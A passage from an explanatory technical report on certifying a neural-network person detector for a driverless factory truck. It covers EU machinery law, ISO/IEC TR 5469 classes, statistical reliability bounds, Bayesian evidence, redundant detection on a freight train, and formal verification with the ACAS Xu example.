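For a frozen network, the last condition matters only when the manufacturer retrains it, but the other three still apply. A frozen network that alone decides whether to stop for a person therefore seems to belong in case 2b until there is an accepted way to check its reliability, even though the group's own example of that case keeps learning.

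### ISO and IEC's classification

ISO/IEC TR 5469 approaches the problem through functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. According to the report, established functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. The report gives an example classification scheme that rates an AI system separately on its role and on how well engineers can assure it.

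The role is the "usage level". The truck examples in this table are invented.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, which can act on the AI's decisions automatically | The network's score triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but with no automatic decisions | A network tells a technician that the camera may be faulty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps write the scanner's stop routine |
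| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps write a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | The network chooses routes, which changes how often the scanner must stop the truck |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | The network counts pallets on an isolated computer |

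The second rating is the "technology class". Engineers can develop and review class I technology with existing functional safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. For class III, nobody knows of any such methods.

One component can contain technology from more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network are class I, but the learned model is more likely to be class II or III, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

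The two ratings together show which approach is open to the manufacturer.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing standards plus additional requirements | No known way to reduce the risk sufficiently, as of 2024 |
| D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At levels A1 to C, the scheme covers only AI that finishes learning during development, but at level D the AI may continue learning in service.

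The truck's manufacturer mainly needs to determine whether the network belongs in class II or class III. It belongs in class II if engineers can say which properties it needs and how to achieve them. Its class therefore depends on the available methods as well as on the network. It may also depend on the task, because the additional methods only have to achieve the risk reduction that the function needs. A manufacturer might be able to justify class II for a function that requires PL b but not for one that requires PL d.

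In both schemes, the obstacle is the lack of a way to assess or assure the network, but their rules sometimes differ. Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept the learning system that warns people near the machine tool. The ISO/IEC scheme puts a warning that adds protection without being critical at level C, where AI may not learn in service. It also has no known solution for class III technology at level C, while Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept a network that nobody can assess, as long as the rest of the machine is safe without it. A manufacturer could try to argue that strong enough separation puts such a network at level D.

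TR 5469, a technical report, describes options. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements. DIN's summary of Part 1 lists requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards. Part 3 will contain application examples. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The draft can still change, so a manufacturer that designs to it may have to revise its work.

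### Three versions of the truck

The manufacturer could build at least three trucks around a neural network.

| | Route-planning truck | Early-slowing truck | Camera-stop truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task of the network | Chooses the route | Slows the truck when it detects a person | Detects people and commands the stop |
| What guarantees the stop | Laser scanner | Laser scanner | The network |
| Case in Mattiuzzo and colleagues | 2a | 2a | 2b, until an accepted method can assess it |
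| Usage level in TR 5469 | C | C | A1 |

All three networks would probably be class II or III. The route-planning truck's network probably doesn't belong at level D, because its routes affect how many people the truck meets. If the network learned to take the truck past the canteen as the quickest way to the loading bay, the scanner would have to stop the truck far more often at lunchtime. The manufacturer would need to set a limit on how often these stops are needed and keep the network within it, for example by closing some aisles to the truck at certain hours.

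In the early-slowing truck, the network reduces the speed while the person is still some distance away. This avoids a sudden stop that could disturb the load and gives the person more time to move. If the network misses someone, the scanner still stops the truck. An investigator might never explain the miss, but the residual risk would not depend on the explanation, provided the manufacturer had assessed the truck as if the network did not exist.

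Changing one speed setting can break that condition, even if the network stays the same. Suppose the scanner's stopping zone reaches 2 metres ahead, because a longer one would stop the truck at every corner. At 2 metres per second the truck needs 1.5 metres to stop, so the scanner is sufficient. A customer then asks for 3 metres per second. If the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, the truck now needs about 3.4 metres, and it will hit a person whom only the scanner has detected. The higher speed is acceptable only if the network detects people earlier, so the network has become part of the safety function and the truck has moved from level C to A1.

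A manufacturer might choose the camera-stop truck, the one in the incident with the crouching worker, despite the difficulties because conventional protection limits what a machine can do. For instance, a scanner that reacts to any obstacle has to be partly switched off when the truck drives up to a pallet, while a network that can tell a person from a pallet could stay on. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, expect AI safety functions to make production more flexible and perhaps to allow processes that conventional safety measures rule out. Conventional equipment can also supervise a network that has a safety task, and a later section examines how far such designs reduce the risk.

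### The dispute over "self-evolving" behaviour

For most machines, the manufacturer can assess whether the product meets the law. Annex I of the Machinery Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For products in Part A, the assessment must always involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products under EU law. For products in Part B, the manufacturer can proceed without a notified body only if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

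The European Parliament's summary of the law lists the six categories in Part A. Four are conventional products, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The sixth is machinery with such a system built in, if the system has not been sold separately. The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether a frozen network qualifies.

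Wolny and colleagues read the phrase as covering only systems that go on developing or learning after the manufacturer has sold them or put them into operation. On that reading, a network that has finished training does not evolve, so the camera-stop truck would fall outside Part A. Wolny and colleagues come from BAuA, from the Fraunhofer institute for software engineering and from Germany's Federal Network Agency, and one of them, Vock, also worked on the 2021 paper with the four cases.

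The testing company Intertek (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that the law applies to what a system can do, regardless of when the learning took place, and that a frozen network is less predictable than ordinary software because its behaviour emerged from training and it responds to patterns that were absent from its training data. Intertek therefore expects most machine-learning safety components to count as self-evolving, including pre-trained neural networks with fixed parameters. It attributes this view to unnamed research and expert interpretations. It also sells assessments of AI systems, so it would gain business if the broad reading prevailed.

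The regulation's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, contain support for both sides. In one, the European Union justifies third-party assessment by citing the "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity" of self-evolving systems. A frozen network is just as data-dependent and opaque, which supports Intertek's position. The next recital exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and that people programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network meets the first condition once it is in service, but it is doubtful whether it meets the second, since nobody programmed its parameters.

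The narrow reading fits the words better. The phrase in Annex I already contains "using machine learning approaches", so if every trained network were self-evolving, "self-evolving" would add nothing. Another recital requires the risk assessment to cover risks that arise during a product's life from an intended evolution of its behaviour, which also suggests that "self-evolving" refers to change after sale. But Intertek's reading better matches the reason for the rule, because fixing a network's parameters does little to address an assessor's concern about opacity.

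The Commission has not settled the question. Its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk AI treat a camera system that detects people and triggers a safe stop as a safety component, but they do not define "self-evolving". The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) clarify that, for machines in the sixth category, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, but they do not say whether a frozen system belongs in that category.

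The Commission is also preparing a guide to the whole regulation, with a working group on AI safety functions. According to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a progress report from the machine-safety software supplier IBF Solutions, the Commission had published four chapters as of November 2026, including those on cybersecurity and vibration. The guide's editors had not yet agreed on the AI chapter. The finished guide will not be legally binding.

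For a person detector sold as a separate product, the dispute may make little difference at first. Wolny and colleagues note that Part B includes protective devices that detect people, whatever technology they use. At the expert group's meeting in April 2026, participants raised concerns that existing standards only partly cover the regulation's requirements, especially those on AI. Until a harmonised standard covers the missing requirements, the manufacturer of such a detector needs a notified body under either reading. After that, the manufacturer could declare conformity itself under the narrow reading.

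The camera-stop truck is a less clear case because its manufacturer builds the detector into the truck instead of selling it separately. Part A explicitly covers built-in systems if they are self-evolving. For machines with a built-in Part B device, Wolny and colleagues say only that the regulation "may" require a notified body. A cautious manufacturer would check its interpretation with a notified body before fixing the design, because the answer affects how much evidence it must collect during training.

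### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 24 July 2026, the European Union published the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that removed machinery from the AI Act's high-risk regime. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes this change as a short-notice amendment that remained contentious for a long time.

The AI Act divides product laws into two groups. For laws in the first group, such as the one on toys, its requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. For laws in the second, only a few of its articles apply, and the requirements have to be added through the product law. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from the first group to the second. The Commission must now write the requirements into the regulation's Annex III by a delegated act, which it adopts itself but the European Parliament or the Council can block. The delegated act must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training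 data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

The European Union justifies the change by citing possible overlaps between the two laws and the need for simpler rules. Ståhl and Romani, who oppose the change, say it followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, which wanted simpler compliance as part of a drive for European competitiveness. The complaint about complexity had other support, since Wolny and colleagues had found in 2025 that the interplay of the two laws complicated an already unstructured collection of requirements. Ståhl and Romani answer that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and it did allow manufacturers, for example, to add AI-specific risks to their existing risk assessment.

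The two trade unionists object that the Omnibus temporarily leaves machinery without binding rules specific to AI. But the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in products to 2 August 2028, which is also the deadline for the delegated act. Those requirements would not have applied to the camera-stop truck before that date even if machinery had stayed under them. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers wait a year longer because of the postponement, but moving machinery adds no further delay.

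Ståhl and Romani's other objection, that nobody knew in August 2026 exactly how the Commission would carry over each requirement, is harder to answer. Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act until there are equivalents for machinery, but Ståhl and Romani stress that a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. A manufacturer designing a truck in 2027 will therefore not know exactly which records the truck's successor will have to keep in 2028.

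They also fear that lawmakers could narrow the term "safety component" until AI-supported braking no longer counts as high-risk. The Omnibus already clarifies that AI meant solely for user assistance or convenience performs no safety function. A manufacturer might be tempted to call the camera-stop network an assistant, but the label would not be enough to exclude it, because the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. "Assistant" would be a fair description of the network in the early-slowing truck, as long as the scanner really is sufficient.

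The new requirements will apply only to AI that is high-risk under the AI Act. A safety component in a machine is high-risk if the law requires a third party to assess it, so the dispute over Annex I matters here too. Wolny and colleagues thought that a frozen person detector would stop being high-risk once a harmonised standard allowed its manufacturer to declare conformity itself. The European Commission disagrees in its draft guidelines, under which the choice of assessment procedure does not affect the classification. According to the law firm Steptoe, a manufacturer can still assess a high-risk system itself against harmonised standards if the product law allows it.

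If a frozen, built-in detector belonged to neither part of Annex I, it would not be high-risk, even though its only purpose is to keep a truck from hitting people. The requirements in the delegated act would then not apply to it, but the general duties to assess and reduce risk would.

### Certified products

A truck manufacturer could avoid some of this work by buying a certified person detector. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine does not need another third-party assessment merely because it contains a safety component that has already passed one.

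It is uncertain whether anyone had certified a neural network for such a function by late 2026, let alone at PL d. Wolny and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI was already used in some assistance functions, such as monitoring the danger zone of circular saws and guiding driverless vehicles, and expected that these could "eventually qualify as safety functions". This suggests that certified examples were at least uncommon, but the paper is not a survey of certificates, so some may have existed.

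If a supplier offers a "certified AI camera", the manufacturer needs to find out which part the certificate covers. It might cover only the computer and its class I software libraries, or a conventional sensor in the same housing, and leave out the network. A certificate for the detector would not cover the truck's brakes. A certificate issued under the old directive remains valid until it expires, but the product needs a supplementary assessment if the Machinery Regulation adds AI requirements that the certificate does not cover. If the certificate does cover the learned parameters, the manufacturer still has to ask how the supplier measured the dangerous failure rate and whether the tests included people crouching with a low sun behind them.

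## Estimating how often the network will fail dangerously

Nobody knows which conditions make the camera network miss people, so an engineer can't calculate its failure rate from the cause, as one could for the older truck with the faulty timer. The manufacturer, or the supplier of a certified detector, has to run the network, count its failures and work out how high the true rate could still be.

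### Failure-free hours

Suppose the truck's stop function fails dangerously at a constant rate of *r* times an hour. The chance of getting through *N* hours without a failure is then e^(−*rN*). A manufacturer that has seen no failures wants to know how large *r* could be before such a clean record became implausible. By a common convention, implausible means a chance below 5%:

e^(−*rN*) = 0.05, so *r* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3.0 / *N*

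After *N* failure-free hours, the manufacturer can claim with 95% confidence that the dangerous failure rate is below about 3.0/*N* per hour. PL d requires a rate below 1 in 1 million per hour, which takes 3.0 million failure-free hours to demonstrate. At 4,000 hours a year, that is 750 machine-years, or 30 years of testing with 25 trucks. One failure-free year with those 25 trucks supports a limit of 3 in 100,000 per hour, which is only enough for PL a.

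The 95% describes how reliable the method is. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1 million, one in 20 tests of this length would still end without a failure.

A test can also succeed with some failures, if it is longer. For *k* failures, the manufacturer looks for the rate at which *k* or fewer would have a 5% chance:

e^(−*rN*) × (1 + *rN* + (*rN*)²/2 + … + (*rN*)^*k*/*k*!) = 0.05

| Failures in the test | *rN* | Hours needed for PL d | Machine-years |
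|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.0 million | 750 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 million | 1,190 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 6.3 million | 1,570 |
| 5 | 10.51 | 10.5 million | 2,630 |

These figures are for the whole stop function. If the manufacturer reserves half the allowance for the camera, computer and brakes, the network needs 6.0 million failure-free hours.

### Encounters with people

A truck in an empty aisle has no one to detect, so most operating hours test the network very little. Counting encounters, the times when a person enters the truck's path, makes more sense. The hourly failure rate is the number of encounters per hour multiplied by the chance that the network misses the person in each one.

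With two encounters an hour, PL d allows one miss in 2 million encounters, and the manufacturer needs 6.0 million encounters without a miss. Collecting them in ordinary service again takes 3.0 million hours. Collecting them on a test track that stages an encounter every 30 seconds takes 50,000 hours, or 12.5 machine-years.

The task is much easier if the factory has fewer encounters. With one every ten hours, PL d allows one miss in 100,000 encounters, and 300,000 encounters without a miss are enough. One truck on the test track could complete them in 2,500 hours. But the claim then holds only for factories where encounters are no more frequent, so the manufacturer has to tell customers what rate it assumed.

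### What the bound assumes

The arithmetic is sound only if the tests resemble real use. Burton defines the failure rate as a weighted sum, in which each input counts as often as it occurs in operation. For the truck:

miss rate = sum over all conditions of (share of encounters in that condition × miss rate in that condition)

Suppose the network misses one in 500 people in low sun and no one in other conditions, and one in 1,000 real encounters happens in low sun. The true miss rate is one in 500,000, four times the PL d limit. In a test hall without loading doors, the same network would complete all 6 million encounters without a miss.

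Burton points out that nobody can know the shares perfectly for a complex system such as automated driving, so any measured rate is an approximation. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares how often features such as weather and road type appear in the tests and in real operation. To account for the uncertainty, it gives the match as a range instead of a single number.

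A network can score well on test images from the kind of place where it will be used and still perform poorly there. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) describes a network that judged from camera images whether a person was in an orchard robot's way. It scored 99.4% on test images from kiwifruit orchards, but did so poorly in an orchard that the developers turned to other methods.

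The bound also assumes that the network stays the same. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. Retraining changes the parameters, so strictly the count restarts at zero. Retraining after every failed test also gives a manufacturer more chances to pass by luck. Each network that is no better than the limit has up to a 5% chance of passing. If 14 networks are tested and each is exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%.

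Conditions must also stay the same. TR 5469 warns that a model can suffer from drift, a gradual change in its inputs or in what they mean, even after a comprehensive analysis of its behaviour. If a factory bought new uniforms or replaced its lamps, for example, the old count would no longer apply to the truck's work.

Finally, the limit of 3.0/*N* assumes that someone notices every failure. If the network misses a worker who then steps aside, the trip looks uneventful in the log. If reviewers catch only half of all misses, a clean record supports a limit of 6.0/*N*.

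*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how reviewers can label each decision by a car's safety monitor. If the monitor let the car continue, what happened next usually shows whether that was right. If it intervened, reviewers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. The reconstruction depends on a model and may be inconclusive.

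### Why 100,000 video frames are not 100,000 trials

Suppose the manufacturer has 100,000 video frames with a person in view, and the network detects the person in all of them. If the frames were independent trials, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the network misses the person in fewer than 3 of every 100,000 such frames.

But the frames come from 20 scenes of 5,000 frames each, and at ten frames a second, each scene lasts a little over eight minutes. Consecutive frames show the same person in the same jacket and the same light, so a network that gets one right will probably get the next one right as well. Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped data:

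effective number of trials = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of frames, *m* is the number of frames per scene, and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two frames from the same scene. The correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. The formula was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide to the bound.

| Correlation within a scene | Effective trials | Upper limit on the miss rate |
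|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.01 | about 2,000 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | about 200 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.01 removes 98% of the evidence. The manufacturer would learn more from one frame in each of 2,001 different scenes than from all 100,000 frames in the last three rows.

The network missed the crouching worker in all 23 frames because whatever caused the first miss was still there for the others. Assuming that misses are independent can therefore be very misleading. If the network misses a person in 2% of frames, that assumption puts the chance of 23 misses in a row at 0.02²³, or less than 1 in 10³⁸.

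Salako and Muhammad count each decision as one trial, not each camera sample. They accept that successive decisions may still be linked, so independence is "only approximate, at best". Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, add a second unknown, the chance that a failure is immediately followed by another. For the truck, a whole encounter is a better unit than a frame, but 50 encounters with the same worker at the same corner on the same afternoon still provide far less evidence than 50 independent trials.

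### The limit on proving high reliability by testing

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that testing cannot demonstrate the very high reliability expected of software on which lives depend, as did Ricky Butler and George Finelli. A common target in aviation is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the bound above, showing that a system meets this target takes 3.0 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of non-stop operation with one copy. Faster computers and more copies shorten the test, but not enough to make it practical.

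Littlewood and Strigini also considered what a clean record tells an observer about the future. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely, the chance of a further *T* hours without failure after *N* clean hours is:

*N* / (*N* + *T*)

When *T* equals *N*, the chance is one half, which means a system with a clean record is only as likely as not to run for the same time again without failing. The truck has 3.0 million clean test hours, but 1,000 trucks would work 40 million hours in ten years. The chance that none of them would fail dangerously in that time is 3/43, or about 7%.

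PL d is a thousand times less demanding than the aviation target. A fleet of 1,000 trucks works 3.0 million hours in nine months, so a large manufacturer could gather the evidence. But the manufacturer needs it before the network controls stopping, when no such fleet exists.

One way around this is to install the network first on trucks that rely on a laser scanner to stop them, and record what the network would have done. Another is to introduce the network in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues for automated vehicles, in which deployment starts small and expands as failure-free operation supports stronger predictions. The people around the early vehicles still bear some of the risk.

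### Using evidence from before the test

The bound of 3.0/*N* doesn't account for what the manufacturer knew before testing. In a Bayesian method, an assessor expresses that knowledge as probabilities for different failure rates, then updates them with the test results. The 95% is then the assessor's degree of belief that the failure rate is below the stated bound.

The weakness of Bayesian inference is that someone has to choose the prior probabilities. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that the result is highly sensitive to this choice when there are few or no failures. It proposes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10 million". The method then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the least confidence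 in the safety claim being assessed.

For a failure-free test, the worst prior is simple. It puts the assessor's 90% at exactly 1 in 10 million, the least favourable value allowed, and the remaining 10% just above the PL d limit. With *a* for the prior confidence, *ε* for the rate of 1 in 10 million and *b* for the limit of 1 in 1 million, the confidence after *N* clean hours is:

*a*·e^(−*εN*) / (*a*·e^(−*εN*) + (1 − *a*)·e^(−*bN*))

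| Prior confidence in 1 in 10 million | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence in PL d | Machine-years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 million | 820 |
| 80% | 1.7 million | 430 |
| 90% | 0.83 million | 210 |
| 95% | none | 0 |

Strong prior evidence can save most of the testing, and an assessor who starts out 95% confident needs none. The source of the prior is therefore very important. Salako and Muhammad list independent test results, robustness analyses, the quality of development and experience with comparable systems as possible sources. They also cite evaluations in which the best pedestrian detectors still missed people. Such results don't translate directly into hourly rates, but they hardly justify 90% confidence that a network will miss someone less than once in 10 million hours.

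In Salako and Muhammad's examples, a log that did not distinguish misses from false alarms could support dangerously optimistic claims once a failure had occurred, even when the assessor tried to use the log cautiously. If the test had no failures, the missing detail made no difference. A later section covers how one failure changes the estimate.

Conservative Bayesian inference can also carry evidence from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of an automated car that had driven in a city in winter and was about to drive there in summer. Difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. The assessor was also 80% confident, for each season, that the car would fail in at most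 1 scenario in 10,000.

The claim was that the network would fail in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in the claim was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving added less and less because the prior beliefs limited how much it could raise confidence. Only the season changed, and probably for the better. A truck manufacturer that moves its network to a different kind of factory can expect to lose at least as much of its evidence.

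### Searching for rare failures in simulation

If failures are concentrated in rare conditions, the manufacturer can test those conditions more often than they occur and correct for it afterwards. This method, called importance sampling, weights each failure by the condition's share of real encounters divided by its share of the tests.

A manufacturer testing the network that misses one person in 500 in low sun might simulate 20,000 encounters, half of them in low sun, and see 20 misses. Low sun accounts for 0.1% of real encounters but 50% of the tests, so each miss has a weight of 0.1 / 50, or 0.002. The estimated miss rate is 20 × 0.002 / 20,000, or one in 500,000. Tests with low sun at its real frequency would take about 10 million encounters to produce 20 misses.

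The method works well for showing that a network is not good enough, but showing that it is good enough is harder because the manufacturer also needs an upper limit on the miss rate in all other conditions. The network missed nobody in the 10,000 simulated encounters without low sun, which supports a miss rate below 3 in 10,000. That upper limit is 600 times the PL d limit. The manufacturer could search for other dangerous conditions, but it can give extra tests only to those it has thought of or that its search program can reach. The estimate also depends on the weight given to each condition, so if low sun were three times as common as assumed, the estimated miss rate would be three times as high.

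According to TR 5469, simulation allows tests that would be dangerous or too expensive in reality, and the correct answer is always known. The report also calls for evidence that simulated results match real ones and, for a simulator that tests perception, arguments that the rendered scenes are realistic. Networks can respond to differences that people cannot see, so a rendered worker who looks realistic to an engineer may still be easier or harder for the network to detect than a real one.

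### The University of Bremen's estimates for a freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, tried to achieve a very low failure rate with a mediocre network. They studied a driverless freight train that travels at up to 120 km/h and uses cameras to detect obstacles on the track. They allowed at most one missed obstacle in 10 million hours, a tenth of the upper limit for PL d.

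Their design has three modules with two channels each. In every module, one channel uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing. The train brakes if any channel reports an obstacle, so the system misses an obstacle only if all six channels miss it. The group assumed that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, and that an obstacle or a degraded image occurs twice a day.

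| Arrangement | Chance of a miss | Misses per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4% | 3.3 in 1,000 |
| One module (two channels) | 0.16% | 1.3 in 10,000 |
| Three modules (six channels) | 4.1 in 1 billion | 3.4 in 10 billion |

The result is almost 300 times better than the limit. The approach also makes testing manageable, because the developers only need to show that each channel misses no more than a few per cent.

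Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) calculated in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* that a simple test would need about 370,000 randomly chosen images to estimate a network's miss rate to within 0.1 percentage points at 99.9% confidence. They considered this test hard to defend because it is difficult to show that the images are representative or that they exercise the whole network.

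Their alternative is to divide the images into classes according to how the network processes them, and to test until every class has been covered. They calculate the number of images needed as a "coupon collector's problem", like working out how many packets a collector has to buy to get every card in a series. The group assumed ten types of obstacle, at most two at a time, which gives 55 combinations. Each combination has three classes of misses and three of false alarms, so there are 330 classes of error to cover. With assumed error rates of 2% for misses and 2% for false alarms, covering them all would take 52,617 images on average.

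To be safe, the group used batches of 90,000 images and ran five, for a total of 450,000. The upper limit on the miss rate was 2.09%. They also estimated that any class the tests had overlooked would contain at most about 1 in 100,000 images.

These planning figures were not measured on a train. No public collection of railway obstacle images existed at the time, so the group invented the classes and error rates and used a network that classifies handwritten digits to try out its method of finding classes.

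Multiplying the six channels' miss rates gives a low final rate only if the channels fail independently, which is difficult to show. If all six missed the same one obstacle in 1,000, perhaps a dark object against dark ballast, the rate would be about 8 in 100,000 hours, more than 800 times the limit. To meet the limit, all six can miss no more than about one obstacle in 830,000. Demonstrating this directly would require testing 2.5 million different obstacles without all six channels missing the same one.

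Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test for independence. For each image, a separate method identifies the pixels that were essential to each channel's answer, and the test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. The test could reveal channels that work in similar ways, but two channels can rely on different pixels and still both miss the same dark object. It therefore does not directly establish that the channels fail independently, which the calculation requires. The group recognises bad weather as a shared cause of failure, and expects at least one channel to detect the poor images and stop the train.

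### Whether a fixed network can have a failure rate

All these estimates treat the network's misses as random events, but a frozen network's errors are systematic. Machinery standards expect manufacturers to prevent systematic software faults through careful specification, review and testing instead of assigning software a failure rate.

The probabilities describe the varied encounters that expose those errors. Researchers have long modelled ordinary safety software in the same way, as a fixed program that receives a random series of demands. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 also uses this idea. According to Burton, it requires numerical acceptance criteria for hazards that arise from a system's limitations even when nothing has broken.

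Statistical methods are a legitimate way to estimate how often a frozen network will fail in stated operating conditions. However, a second copy of the network is not a useful backup, because all copies share the same weaknesses. Gleirscher and colleagues note that under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only against random hardware faults. They therefore use a different standard, ANSI/UL 4600, to include the errors that remain in a trained network.

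An average can also hide who bears the risk. Suppose 1,000 trucks work in 100 factories, ten in each, and fail dangerously at an average rate of 5 times in 10 million hours, which is within PL d. If all the failures happen in the one factory whose loading doors face the morning sun, the rate there is 5 in 100,000 hours, which is only PL a, and its workers are exposed to two dangerous failures a year.

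The manufacturer could instead make a separate claim for each kind of site, or a single claim based on the worst kind that the operating conditions allow. Either would be less misleading than a fleet average, but evidence from easy sites would count for little at difficult ones. If each of ten kinds of site needed its own demonstration of PL d, the manufacturer would have to collect 30 million failure-free hours in total.

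## Limiting the risk with proofs and conventional safeguards

Testing can take millions of hours and never rules out a dangerous error. A manufacturer can also limit the risk without counting or explaining the network's errors. Formal verification can prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. Conventional safeguards can keep the truck from hitting people when the output is wrong.

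### How a verifier works

A verifier is a program that takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a forbidden output, and tries to prove that no input in the range produces that output. Unlike a test, which runs one input at a time through the network, it calculates with the whole range at once.

The small network from the earlier example is enough to show the steps. Its inputs are a shape's contrast, *x*₁, and its height in the image, *x*₂, and the truck stops if the score exceeds 0.5:

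*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂)

score = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose the manufacturer wants to prove that the truck stops for any shape with a contrast from 0.8 to 1 and a height from 0.4 to 0.6. The forbidden output is a score of 0.5 or less. The verifier works out the lowest and highest value of each unit, then adds them:

- *h*₁ is lowest when both inputs are low (0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2) and highest when both are high (1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.6).
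- *h*₂ is lowest at low contrast and great height (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2) and highest in the opposite corner (1 − 0.4 = 0.6).
- The score therefore lies somewhere between 0.4 and 1.2.

A lower bound of 0.4 is below the threshold, so the proof has failed, but the property may still be true. The unit *h*₁ reaches 0.2 only at a height of 0.4, and *h*₂ only at a height of 0.6, so no shape can make both units reach 0.2. The bounds are correct but too wide because the method treats the two units as independent.

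The verifier can tighten the bounds by cutting the range of heights into pieces and repeating the calculation for each one.

| Number of pieces | Span of heights in each piece | Lower bound on the score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

With four pieces, the score is at least 0.55 in each. The pieces cover the whole range, so the truck stops for all of the infinitely many inputs in it. This method is called branch and bound.

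Because both units in this example stay above zero throughout the range, the verifier can also take a shortcut by ignoring the "max" and adding the two formulas. The sum, 2*x*₁ − 1, is at least 0.6. A unit that can fall on either side of zero needs two separate cases, so each additional unit of this kind can double the total. A network with 300 of them could require more than 10⁹⁰ cases.

If the property is false, the verifier may find an input that breaks it, which gives the manufacturer a specific failure to work on. For instance, when the manufacturer extends the range down to a contrast of 0.7, a shape at height 0.5 gets a score of 0.4, and the truck keeps going.

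### ACAS Xu

Before 2017, specialised verifiers could handle only tiny networks, with perhaps 10 or 20 units in a single hidden layer. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified much larger networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. Its developers had stored the best manoeuvres in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it in the memory of certified aircraft computers. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks of 300 units each, which together needed less than 3 megabytes.

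Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn left or right. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered these simulations insufficient for the networks, since a faulty response could lie between the tested points.

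"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports checks of ten properties on networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property is that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead, and the tool proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied. Proving another property for 41 of the 45 networks took more than four days of computing, and the tool ran out of time on the other four.

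A third result shows that a verifier can work correctly but check a property that does not describe what the developers need. The group expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The tool found violations on 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. These later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

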